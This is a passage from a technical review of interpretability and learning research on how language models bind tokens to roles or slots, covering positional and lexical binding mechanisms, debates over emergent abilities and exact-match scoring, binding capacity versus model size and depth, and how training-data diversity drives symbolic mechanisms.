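The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves pie?" In "Ann loves pie", the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, because "Ann" comes first and information in these models only moves forwards. A search for the word that goes with pie would therefore not find "Ann". But the vector at "pie" can hold a pointer back to "Ann", which the model can follow once the question mentions pie.

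The activation might have contained the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. Copying the activation did not make the model say "cod", but copying from the next layer, where retrieval had already taken place, did. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer to "cod", which failed because the word was not in the original prompt.

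Which mechanism dominates depends on the group's place in the list and the answer's place within its group. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups, but for groups in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers given by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In the middle, the model often chose a group near the right one, as if it tracked position only roughly. When the answer came first in its group, the model relied more on the reflexive mechanism, and when it came last, more on the lexical one. When the answer came in the middle of a three-word group, the model used both.

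Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise this in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, the group that the positional mechanism points to, and its width σ depends on where that group is in the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add a bonus to a single group, i_L or i_R. Fitted weights set the size of each term. The next table shows how closely versions of the formula match the predictions of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 is a perfect match:

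| Version | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

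Position explains a good deal of the model's behaviour, but the sharper mechanisms are needed to pick out the right group. The main comparison, in which the full formula averages 0.95 and exact position alone averages 0.44, makes position look weaker than it is. Exact position puts all the probability on one group, so it does badly whenever the model spreads probability over several groups, and it scores lower than giving every group an equal chance. When a bell curve is used instead, position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84.

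The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and two of these showed it on all ten binding tasks. It also held when the wording varied from group to group. As filler text grew longer, the lexical mechanism in Gemma 2 2B weakened and the model relied more on the positional mechanism, which became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

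The three mechanisms support the template account to different degrees. A pointer to the second group works whatever words the group contains, so it separates the structure from its fillers as a slot does. A lexical search depends on the word in the question, and a reflexive pointer is tied to the answer word. These results broadly fit Swaminathan and colleagues' conjecture that templates in transformers would use both position and content. But in a clone graph, a slot in the middle of a list holds its token as firmly as one at either end. Language models seem to hold many bindings less evenly, which may partly explain why the models that Niu and colleagues tested returned the first and last words of a list more reliably than those in between.

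## Do these abilities appear at particular model sizes?

Some abilities of language models seem to appear only above a certain size, and Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that templates could explain why. They propose that spare capacity helps a model learn complex templates. A small model would learn only the templates for easy tasks, and larger models would also learn those for harder tasks, so different abilities would appear at different sizes. They also expect a larger training set to supply templates that a smaller one lacks.

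The proposal is about what training finds, which can be less than what a model could store. A small model might have room for a graph that rolls the columns of a matrix, but expectation-maximisation can settle on a poorer solution instead. *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models* (2019) makes a similar conjecture about other models with hidden variables. If training starts with many more hidden variables than the data require, it should recover the right ones, along with duplicates and rarely active variables that can be removed afterwards.

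Harder tasks can need larger models than easier ones even if accuracy on every task rises gradually with model size. A separate claim is that accuracy on a single task rises abruptly, which would make new abilities hard to predict. For the template hypothesis to hold, hard tasks must require more capacity, but accuracy doesn't have to rise abruptly.

### Emergent abilities and how to score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's examples, accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs well above it. GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest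 GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues thought the architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM, another Google model, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change to either.

Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the model size at which an ability appears, and that size does seem to have fallen. In their survey, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B, released two years later, does better than guessing with 1.5 billion parameters.

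In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a five-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and each token is right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
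|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising a model's per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 is a substantial improvement, as is raising it from 0.80 to 0.95. Exact-match scoring of the whole sequence makes this look like a leap from almost nothing to mostly right, while the count of wrong tokens shows steady progress. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 3% accuracy has a better than even chance of getting all of 20 questions wrong, and so appearing unable to do the task.

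Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether arithmetic ability jumps at a particular model size, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Even under exact-match scoring, a larger test set showed that the small models performed above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

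Multiple-choice answers are often a single token, so errors can't compound across tokens, but the score still has a threshold. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on a question with two options, the score goes from 0 to 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored LaMDA using the probabilities, the jumps went away.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was already improving in models whose accuracy was still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because they could not use it to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. The two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret the measurements. A jump in exact-match accuracy can matter in practice, since a calculator that gets every digit right is far more useful than one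 that gets 80% of them right, but it is weak evidence that the model has started to compute the answer in a new way.

### What repeated training runs show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps in ability are. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another view, that many supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which improves predictably, combined with training to follow instructions. Newer experiments have changed the question by training many models of the same size.

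Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models at each size, changing only the random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to longer numbers and others hardly at all. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

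Researchers usually train one model per size, which can make a smooth trend look like a jump. Suppose a training run succeeds 20% of the time for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. With one run of each, there is a 64% chance that the models below some size fail and the rest succeed, as if the ability appeared at that size. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model fails even though a smaller one succeeded.

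The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the prediction error on the worst token of each answer. They also found clusters in pretrained models when they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retrained it each time on news text with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies relearned the multiple-choice format and others stayed near 0%. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version relearned it. This is a serious problem for the view that better metrics remove every jump, since a single model can have or lack an ability. The idea of a critical size has an equally serious problem, because in the addition task a few runs began to succeed at sizes well below the one where most did.

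Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size that differed in their random seed. The tasks included repeating a sequence and completing a pattern, which are close to what a template does. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. The timing of this rise varied between runs, and some small models never showed it. All ten versions learned the repetition task at 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

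The jump coincided with a change in which tokens the attention heads attended to. For repetition, one head went from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and another learned to find the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, changing nothing else, and this recovered most of the improvement. So the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens. In a synthetic task, adding heads made the patterns easier to learn. These results are good evidence for a transformer version of Swaminathan and colleagues' hypothesis, in which extra capacity makes training more likely to find a solution, although the tests used single prompts and fairly small models.

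In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose another way spare capacity could help. In their simplified, exactly solvable model, a network of width N keeps the N features that most reduce its total error. A feature's value is its task's frequency times its importance within that task. Suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another 8%, and the features within each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The most valuable features of the common task have values of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10, while the best feature of the rare task has a value of 0.08. A network with room for three features therefore learns only the common task, and a network with room for four begins to learn the rare one.

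The smaller network could represent the rare task if it had nothing else to learn, but common examples overwrite the little it learns from each rare example. Huang and colleagues then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

This explanation only partly applies to clone graphs. The training set for LIALT (the list and matrix tasks) has the same number of examples of every operation, so none is rare, though some may be more complex. Also, a round of expectation-maximisation normally uses the whole training text at once, so the model has no chance to forget rare examples between seeing them.

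### How strong is the evidence from clone graphs?

In clone graphs, accuracy clearly depends on capacity. The main evidence is that LIALT accuracy rises from zero to about 90% as the over-allocation ratio increases from 0.1 to 3. Accuracy on GINC is also lower with ten clones per token than with 50, but the smaller graph probably has too few states to represent the data, so this comparison doesn't test whether spare capacity helps training.

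The improvement between ratios of 1 and 3 is more informative, because the model with a ratio of 1 should already have roughly enough clones. If it does, training must have failed to use them well. One could check this directly by removing the unused clones from the largest model after training. If the pruned model were no bigger than the model with a ratio of 1 and just as accurate as before pruning, a lack of storage capacity could not explain why the smaller model did worse.

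It is less clear whether difficult operations need more capacity than easy ones. Single items and matrix diagonals appear first as capacity grows, and rolling columns appears last, as the hypothesis predicts. But single items are also the shortest answers, and the scoring seems to favour short answers. Swaminathan and colleagues don't state a scoring rule, but their numbers fit one that counts each prompt as right or wrong, with no credit for a nearly correct answer. For example, five correct answers out of seven would give their score of 0.71 with a standard error of 0.17.

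Reversing a list and shifting it forward are fairer to compare because their answers are the same length. At a ratio of 1, the model followed 70% of the instructions to reverse a list and none of the instructions to shift it forward. With worked examples, it reversed the list correctly only 12% of the time and never shifted it forward correctly. Each task had too few prompts to rank the two reliably by difficulty.

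Exact-match scoring could in principle account for some of the steep rises, but probably for less than a calculation assuming independent errors suggests. Under that assumption, per-token accuracy on a six-token answer would have to rise only from about 0.70 to 0.98 for example-based reversal to rise from 0.12 to 0.88. But errors in a clone graph are far from independent, because when the graph retrieves the wrong template, nearly the whole answer is wrong.

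Answer length isn't the whole explanation, because the models also differ on single-item tasks, where errors can't multiply. With instructions, the model with a ratio of 0.3 never returned the first item of a list, while the model with a ratio of 1 did so for eight of nine prompts. However, the graph's answer comes from its most probable path, so a modest shift in probability could still turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends comparing continuous scores across sizes and random seeds to distinguish such threshold effects from a change in what the model computes. Swaminathan and colleagues mention Schaeffer and colleagues' argument but report only right and wrong answers for LIALT.

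The four ratios are too far apart to locate a threshold. Each is about three times the one before, and tripling the number of states multiplies the number of possible transitions by nine. The largest model therefore has about 900 times as many possible transitions as the smallest. The published results would look the same whether accuracy rose smoothly between two neighbouring models or jumped at some point between them. Testing ten ratios between 0.3 and 3, with several random starts at each, would be much more informative.

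These ratios also do not correspond to transformer sizes. A transformer has no fixed number of clones per token, and all tokens share the parameters in its layers, heads and perceptrons. A clone graph's success at a ratio of 3 therefore does not indicate how many parameters a language model would need.

### How many bindings can a language model hold?

Templates also need working slots, and the number a model can fill at once might depend on its size too. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures this number with prompts that list K names, each paired with a one-word task, and then ask for one name's task. Some prompts put unrelated filler text before the question.

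Their main measure, K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from its level with one pair to chance. They estimated it for 12 open models with at most 3 billion parameters, from curves of recall against K. For the 11 models whose K₅₀ was within the measured range, the best fit was

K₅₀ = c · N^0.82

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the size of a model therefore multiplies its capacity by about 1.8. The fit works out at roughly 11 pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 27 for one with 3 billion. It explains 73% of the variation (in logarithms), and some models are far from the line. OPT-1.3B, for example, held 38 pairs, nearly three times what the formula gives. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the formula after seeing the data, and the 11 models come from only four families, so it needs a new test.

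Recall fell gradually as the lists grew, with no sharp limit on the number of pairs. On a typical fitted curve, a model retains about two-thirds of its recall at half of K₅₀ and one-third at twice K₅₀.

A broader survey of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters gave a less regular picture. It used a coarser measure, the smallest tested K at which recall was below the halfway point, and could not measure beyond 24:

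| Family | Parameters (billions) | Pairs at which recall fell below halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |
| OPT | 1.3, 6.7 | 10, 24 or more |

Pythia hardly improves over a 29-fold increase in size, and the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters does worse than the one with 3 billion. Models from before 2023 had a median score of 3, compared with 16 for newer ones. Exceptions included OPT-6.7B among the older models and OLMoE, which scored only 6, among the newer ones. The models differ in data and architecture, among other things, so the survey can't show which of these differences matters.

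A score of 3 is also close to the lowest possible, so the measure can barely distinguish weak binding from none. A model that ignored the names and picked one of the listed tasks at random would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so it would score 2 or 3. The older models probably do better than random picking. In a separate test with eight pairs, four models with low scores were right 27% to 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picking.

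The two measurements do not agree well even on the same model. OPT-1.3B scored 10 in the survey and 38 on the finer curves. The GPT-2 models scored 3 in the survey, but in the later measurement they did too badly with a single pair to be included. I therefore trust the general trend with size among models below 3 billion parameters more than any particular count.

Small models can do much better if they are trained directly on the task. A transformer with 5 million parameters learned to handle about 3.7 pairs, where the formula would give 0.14. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against reading this as a 26-fold gain, because the two figures measure different things and a capacity below one pair makes no sense. The result does show that a network this small can bind several pairs, and that the formula describes what general pretraining happens to produce. Success again depended heavily on the random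 seed.

Capacity for pairs also differs from the capacity in Swaminathan and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns which patterns training finds. The experiment varies how many links a model can use at once in a very simple pattern. The results are good evidence that binding tends to improve with size, at least among smaller models, but they show no sign of a size at which it suddenly appears.

### Depth can matter separately from size

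Networks with the same parameter count can also differ in depth and width. In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, Chen and Zou (2024) studied a template task in which a network labels a sequence by its pattern of repeated tokens. For instance, "A A B" and "C C D" get one label, and "A B B" and "C D D" get another. Chen and Zou prove that a network with a single attention layer can't label every sequence correctly, however many heads it has, but that two layers with one head each are enough.

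A case with two tokens shows why. Suppose the network must give a high score to AA and BB, where the tokens match, and a low score to AB and BA, where they don't. In Chen and Zou's networks, a single layer adds up separate contributions from each position, so the score of a pair is f(first token) + g(second token). But then

score(AA) + score(BB) = f(A) + f(B) + g(A) + g(B) = score(AB) + score(BA)

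The matching pairs can't both score higher than the non-matching pairs. With two layers, the first layer can compare the tokens with each other, and the second can read the result. In trained two-layer networks, Chen and Zou saw repeated tokens attend to each other in the first layer, much as symbol abstraction heads compare tokens in Llama.

In a harder version of the task, the prompt pairs several sequences with answers, and the network has to find the answer that goes with a new sequence's template. Chen and Zou construct a three-layer network that works out the templates, attaches each answer to its template, and finds the match. When they trained networks on the task, those with one or two layers did no better than guessing, those with three succeeded, and those with four learned faster. They have not proved that two layers are too few, so the two-layer networks may have failed because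 of how they were trained.

This threshold is much sharper than any in the studies of model size, and it concerns the number of steps a network can take in sequence. A wide one-layer network can have far more parameters than a narrow two-layer one and still fail. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' addition task, one-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never generalised to longer numbers at any width.

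The proof applies to simplified networks that have no multilayer perceptrons and use a different attention function from ordinary transformers. A perceptron after the attention layer could combine the contributions in ways other than addition, so the argument above would not apply to a network that has one. The large language models in this debate have dozens of layers, far more than either template task needs, but depth could still limit them on tasks that chain many such steps. Chen and Zou estimate that their method would need six layers to follow a chain of three links in a prompt, two for each link.

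## What training data make a network learn roles instead of memorising tokens?

A network with enough layers can compare tokens, but its training data determine whether it needs to. Suppose a network learns the ABA and ABB rules from prompts in which "cat", "dog" and "cow" always play role A, and "red", "blue" and "green" always play role B. It could get every training prompt right by memorising which words belong to which role, but then fail when "red" appears in role A. A clone-structured causal graph avoids this problem because its hand-written rebinding procedure treats all new tokens alike, whereas a transformer has to learn to do so from examples.

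### Template tasks with wildcards

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a string of ordinary tokens and *wildcards*, placeholders that tokens can fill. A wildcard takes the same token everywhere it occurs. Different wildcards take different tokens, and none takes a token that the template already contains. With Greek letters for wildcards, the template ααβST matches QQRST. It doesn't match QQQST, because α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, because β would be S, which is already in the template.

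Their simplest task is to tell whether two symbols are the same. The template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. A network might train on AA and BB (both +1) and AB and BA (both −1), then have to label CC and CD. Memorising the training strings doesn't help with these new strings, so the network has to use the relation between the two positions.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer can learn any task of this kind that has numerical labels, as long as no string matches two templates. With high probability, its error on unseen symbols is at most

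C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ sets how certain the guarantee is, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one token fills a wildcard in an example. If two wildcards draw evenly from 100 tokens, each token appears in 2% of examples, so ρ = 50. Drawing more examples from the same 100 tokens reduces only the first term. Halving the second term takes four times as many tokens. The formula is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a network with a small vocabulary must fail.

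The proof works because attention compares positions with each other. The two positions match in AA and CC but not in AB or CD, whatever the letters are. However, the proof assumes that training adjusts only the network's last layer. In experiments with ordinary training, two-layer transformers also got better at handling new symbols as the training set grew. Each set of n examples drew its symbols from an alphabet of n tokens, so these experiments can't separate the effects of more examples and more tokens.

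The networks needed a lot of data for such simple tasks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reduced the amount about tenfold on several of these tasks by adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes it easier for the head to attend to identical tokens.

### Why unseen symbols are hard to produce

The labels +1 and −1 are familiar even when the symbols are new, but in next-token prediction the answer can itself be a new symbol. The simplest case is copying, where the template α has the answer α. A network that has learned to answer A with A, B with B and C with C must then answer the new symbol D with D.

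Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and very long token vectors makes no progress on D at the start of training, even while it improves on A, B and C. If eₓ is the vector for token x, training builds up a copying matrix that is roughly the sum of eₓeₓᵀ over the training tokens. Applied to D, this matrix gives

Σₓ eₓ (eₓ · e_D)

Long random vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so every product eₓ · e_D is close to zero and the network outputs almost nothing. Adding b times the identity matrix, where b is another trainable number, fixes this. The new term contributes b times the vector of any token, including b·e_D for D, and training on A, B and C is enough to increase b.

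Copying several unseen symbols causes a further problem. *To See the Unseen* reports that the vectors a transformer uses to score unseen tokens become nearly identical during training. None of these tokens is ever the right answer, so training pushes all their vectors away from the same internal states, and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrinks the remaining differences. On logic problems, a transformer with an added copying head could handle one unseen symbol if it had trained on 9,600 different symbols, but it failed when every symbol in the problem was unseen. Freezing all the token vectors at their random starting values solved this by keeping them distinct.

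The same thing happens to some extent in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between these tokens' vectors is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. A transformer could therefore have the right template and still fail on unseen tokens because it can't tell them apart.

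### Bursty data and rare classes

The idea that data matter this much goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth character for the network to label. Each kind of character kept its label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look for the answer earlier in the sequence. They then tested the networks on new characters with randomly assigned labels, which a network can only get right by looking earlier in the sequence.

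In-context learning needed many *bursty* sequences and many classes, each of them rare. Here, a sequence is bursty if the final character's class appears three times among the eight examples. When 90% of sequences were bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. It also improved when each class had several possible labels, or when the characters within a class looked more varied. These changes make memorising harder or less useful.

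Networks that learned well from context usually memorised poorly, and vice versa. Chan and colleagues trained a network to do both by using data in which the frequency of a class was inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words in natural languages. The network memorised the common classes and used the context to classify new ones.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derive much of this mathematically for a two-layer transformer without perceptrons. The network has to recall which token followed a given token earlier in the prompt. It first memorises the usual partners of common tokens. Once it has done so, most prompts produce almost no error, so there is little left to drive the formation of an induction head. The training signal for the induction head shrinks by the factor

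r + (1 − r)·v

where r is the share of rare tokens and v is how often a common token has an unusual partner. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the factor is 0.145, so the induction head gets about a seventh of the signal it would get without memorisation. Raising r to 0.5 increases the factor to 0.525. Burstiness works in the other direction. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long prompt instead of once, the signal is about three times as strong.

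### Swapping a role inside a network

An induction head doesn't need to identify a token's role. Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb studied roles directly in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained networks, mostly transformers with GPT-2 Small's 12-layer design, from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt uses four different tokens drawn at random and has one complete example followed by the first two tokens of another, with no separators. After `P Q P K M` the answer is K, and after `P Q Q K M` it is M.

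The third token is the one that reveals the rule. To isolate its role, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at this token over 1,000 ABA prompts, separately for each layer, which gives the vector ê_A. The average over 1,000 ABB prompts gives ê_B. Both sets of prompts use the same tokens and differ only in the rule. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the vector z at the third token to

z − ê_A + ê_B

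in every layer, and did the reverse in ABB prompts. The input tokens stayed the same. If the network now answers `P Q P K M` with M, the prompt has flipped. The *flip rate* is the share of test prompts on which the network gives exactly the other rule's answer after the swap. A swap that merely confused the network could still produce the other rule's answer up to about half the time by chance, so only rates well above 50% are strong evidence.

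### Four ways to vary the training data

Li and Webb varied the diversity of the data in four ways, generally measuring the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy:

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Near 100% with 500 or more |
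| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

The number of prompts is the least informative of these factors, because networks trained on very few prompts also failed on new prompts, so they had no general rule for the swap to change.

Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens answered new prompts correctly, but their low flip rate suggests that they did so without a representation of roles that worked for every token. All the training sets in this comparison had 2 million prompts, but a small vocabulary allows far fewer combinations. Fifty tokens allow 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 2, or about 11 million, possible prompts, so the training set contained nearly a fifth of them. With 500 tokens, it contained less than one in 60,000. Li and Webb think the networks with small vocabularies relied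 on simple statistics of individual tokens, but they don't identify the shortcut.

Example length confounds the comparison between two and ten rules. The two rules have three tokens each, while the ten have five, such as ABCBA and AABBA. The higher flip rate with ten rules could therefore come from longer examples, more rules, or both.

Tying tokens to roles tests whether networks take the shortcut described at the start of this section. When all tokens were tied, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. Accuracy on prompts of the same kind stayed near 100%. Li and Webb then tested the networks with the roles of the two halves swapped. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on fully tied tokens failed this test, while networks trained on untied tokens passed.

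With much larger vocabularies, networks passed the reversed-role test even when every token had been tied to one role. The shortcut was just as reliable as before, but using it would have meant memorising the roles of thousands of tokens, whereas comparing the third token with the first two works for all of them. A large vocabulary seems to favour learning roles by making the shortcut harder to learn.

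Li and Webb measured the flip rates for tied tokens on reversed-role prompts, which the fully tied networks already got wrong, so the low flip rate adds less evidence beyond the low accuracy than it seems to. The 98% for untied tokens is hard to reconcile with the 5% in the vocabulary comparison, since both appear to describe networks with 100 tokens and two rules. Perhaps the measurements come from different points in training.

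### What happens with longer training

When Li and Webb kept training the networks with vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens long after they had become accurate, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. Limited diversity therefore delayed role representations in these networks but did not prevent them. A much smaller, two-layer network already had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate. Spare capacity seems to have given the larger networks a shortcut, whereas Swaminathan and colleagues expect it to help a model find templates.

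Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found the opposite effect of long training. They took BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, from various stages of training and gave them sentences of the form "The ___ is ___" with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. They then used a classifier to read each blank's part of speech, which can be determined from its position, from the models' internal activity. The classifier's accuracy on random vectors rose early in the models' training but had fallen to chance by the end. Transformers trained on artificial data also lost the ability to infer roles from position.

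These results are compatible because the training data and the tests differ. In English, a word's usual part of speech is a good guide to its role, so a model keeps benefiting from memorising it. In Li and Webb's untied prompts, a token gives no information about its role, so there is no such association to memorise. Li and Webb also drew their test tokens from the training vocabulary, while a random vector is new to the network. Longer training could strengthen a network's use of roles for familiar tokens while making it worse at handling unfamiliar ones.

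Anand and colleagues found that networks trained on the artificial data never learned to use context unless some tokens could be either nouns or adjectives. Making 10% of tokens ambiguous in this way was enough. Ambiguity didn't make the ability last, but replacing all the token vectors with new random ones every 1,000 steps did. When they did this only in the first part of training, the network could later memorise common tokens and still handle new ones. Periodic replacement also stops the vectors of unseen tokens from becoming nearly identical, and *To See the Unseen* attributes its benefit to this.

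### Does the network have to be a transformer?

Li and Webb also tested whether particular features of transformers are necessary for learning roles. They used a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and removed one feature at a time:

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100% |
| Separate perceptron weights for each position | 100% |
| Same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
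| Small perceptron in place of the dot product in attention | About 90% |
| Plain multilayer perceptron, no attention | 100% |

The plain perceptron receives all the token vectors joined into one long vector. Its flip rate reached 100% in all five training runs, but it needed about 40,000 steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Tying tokens to roles lowered its flip rate much as it did for transformers, and a larger vocabulary again helped it pass the reversed-role test.

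Li and Webb's result doesn't conflict with Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that multilayer perceptrons can't learn template tasks for unseen symbols, however much data they get. The proof covers perceptrons with separate input weights for every token at every position. Training never adjusts the weights for unseen symbols such as C and D, so these keep their random starting values, and the network can't match C in the first position with C in the second. Li and Webb's perceptron uses the same token vector in every position, and its test tokens all come from the training vocabulary, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

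Sharing vectors across positions can be enough even for unseen symbols. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, describe a perceptron with four hidden units that tells whether two vectors are the same. Let u be the sum of the numbers in the first vector and v the sum for the second. The network computes

f = |u + v| − c·|u − v|

and answers "same" if f is positive. For identical vectors, u = v, so the second term vanishes and f = 2|u|. For two different random vectors, f is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan(c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 94% for c = 10. Nothing in the formula depends on which symbols occurred in training. In experiments, perceptrons learned to recognise sameness from few training symbols when training changed their internal representations a lot. When those representations barely changed, the perceptrons needed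 far more symbols.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that multilayer perceptrons, like transformers, move from memorising to in-context learning as the training tasks become more diverse. The transformers generally needed somewhat less diversity. In a task that involved predicting a number from worked examples, the plain perceptrons failed once the prompt had more than 26 of them.

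Li and Webb's results support the claim that attention isn't necessary for symbolic mechanisms when the prompts are short and the data very diverse. They don't support the broader conclusion Li and Webb draw, that data diversity rather than architecture is the main cause of these mechanisms. Architecture made a large difference in Chan and colleagues' experiments, where recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on data that produced in-context learning in transformers. LSTMs did learn in context on GINC, so the importance of architecture also depends on the task.

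### Does a high flip rate show slot binding?

A high flip rate shows that the network represents the rule in a form that works for many different tokens, but not how the network fills the rule with tokens. The swap changes only the third token of the complete example and leaves K and M unchanged. A network could therefore get a high flip rate by storing a single switch between "copy the first of the last two tokens" and "copy the second". In the template account's terms, the swap selects a different template, so the measurement gives little information about whether K and M occupy slots.

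Even the ten-rule experiment has this limit, because Li and Webb describe the swap only for ABABA and ABABB, which differ in one token. A harder test would use the same method to turn any of the ten rules into any other. The method could also exaggerate the effect, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. Adding the role difference again in every layer may therefore change the activations in later layers more than a real change of rule would.

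The evidence about the last two tokens is less direct. Li and Webb trained linear classifiers on the activity at the final position under one rule and tested them under the other. In layers 0 to 4, the classifiers perfectly tracked which of the two tokens had role A. From layer 7 onwards, they tracked which token was the correct answer. Li and Webb interpret this as a rotation, in which the network holds the two tokens in separate parts of its activity, then turns these parts according to the rule so that the correct token ends up where the output layer reads it.

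This resembles binding, since each token has its own place according to its role. However, the classifiers were always used on the same two tokens, so their results can't show that the arrangement carries over to other tokens. As in Llama, the roles may also just be positions.

The rotation also differs from what Yang and colleagues found in Llama. The small networks developed symbol abstraction heads, which work out the rule, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads to apply it. Li and Webb suggest that those heads might need more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, to develop. Their results therefore identify conditions that favour the first stage of Llama's circuit but don't explain how the other two stages develop.

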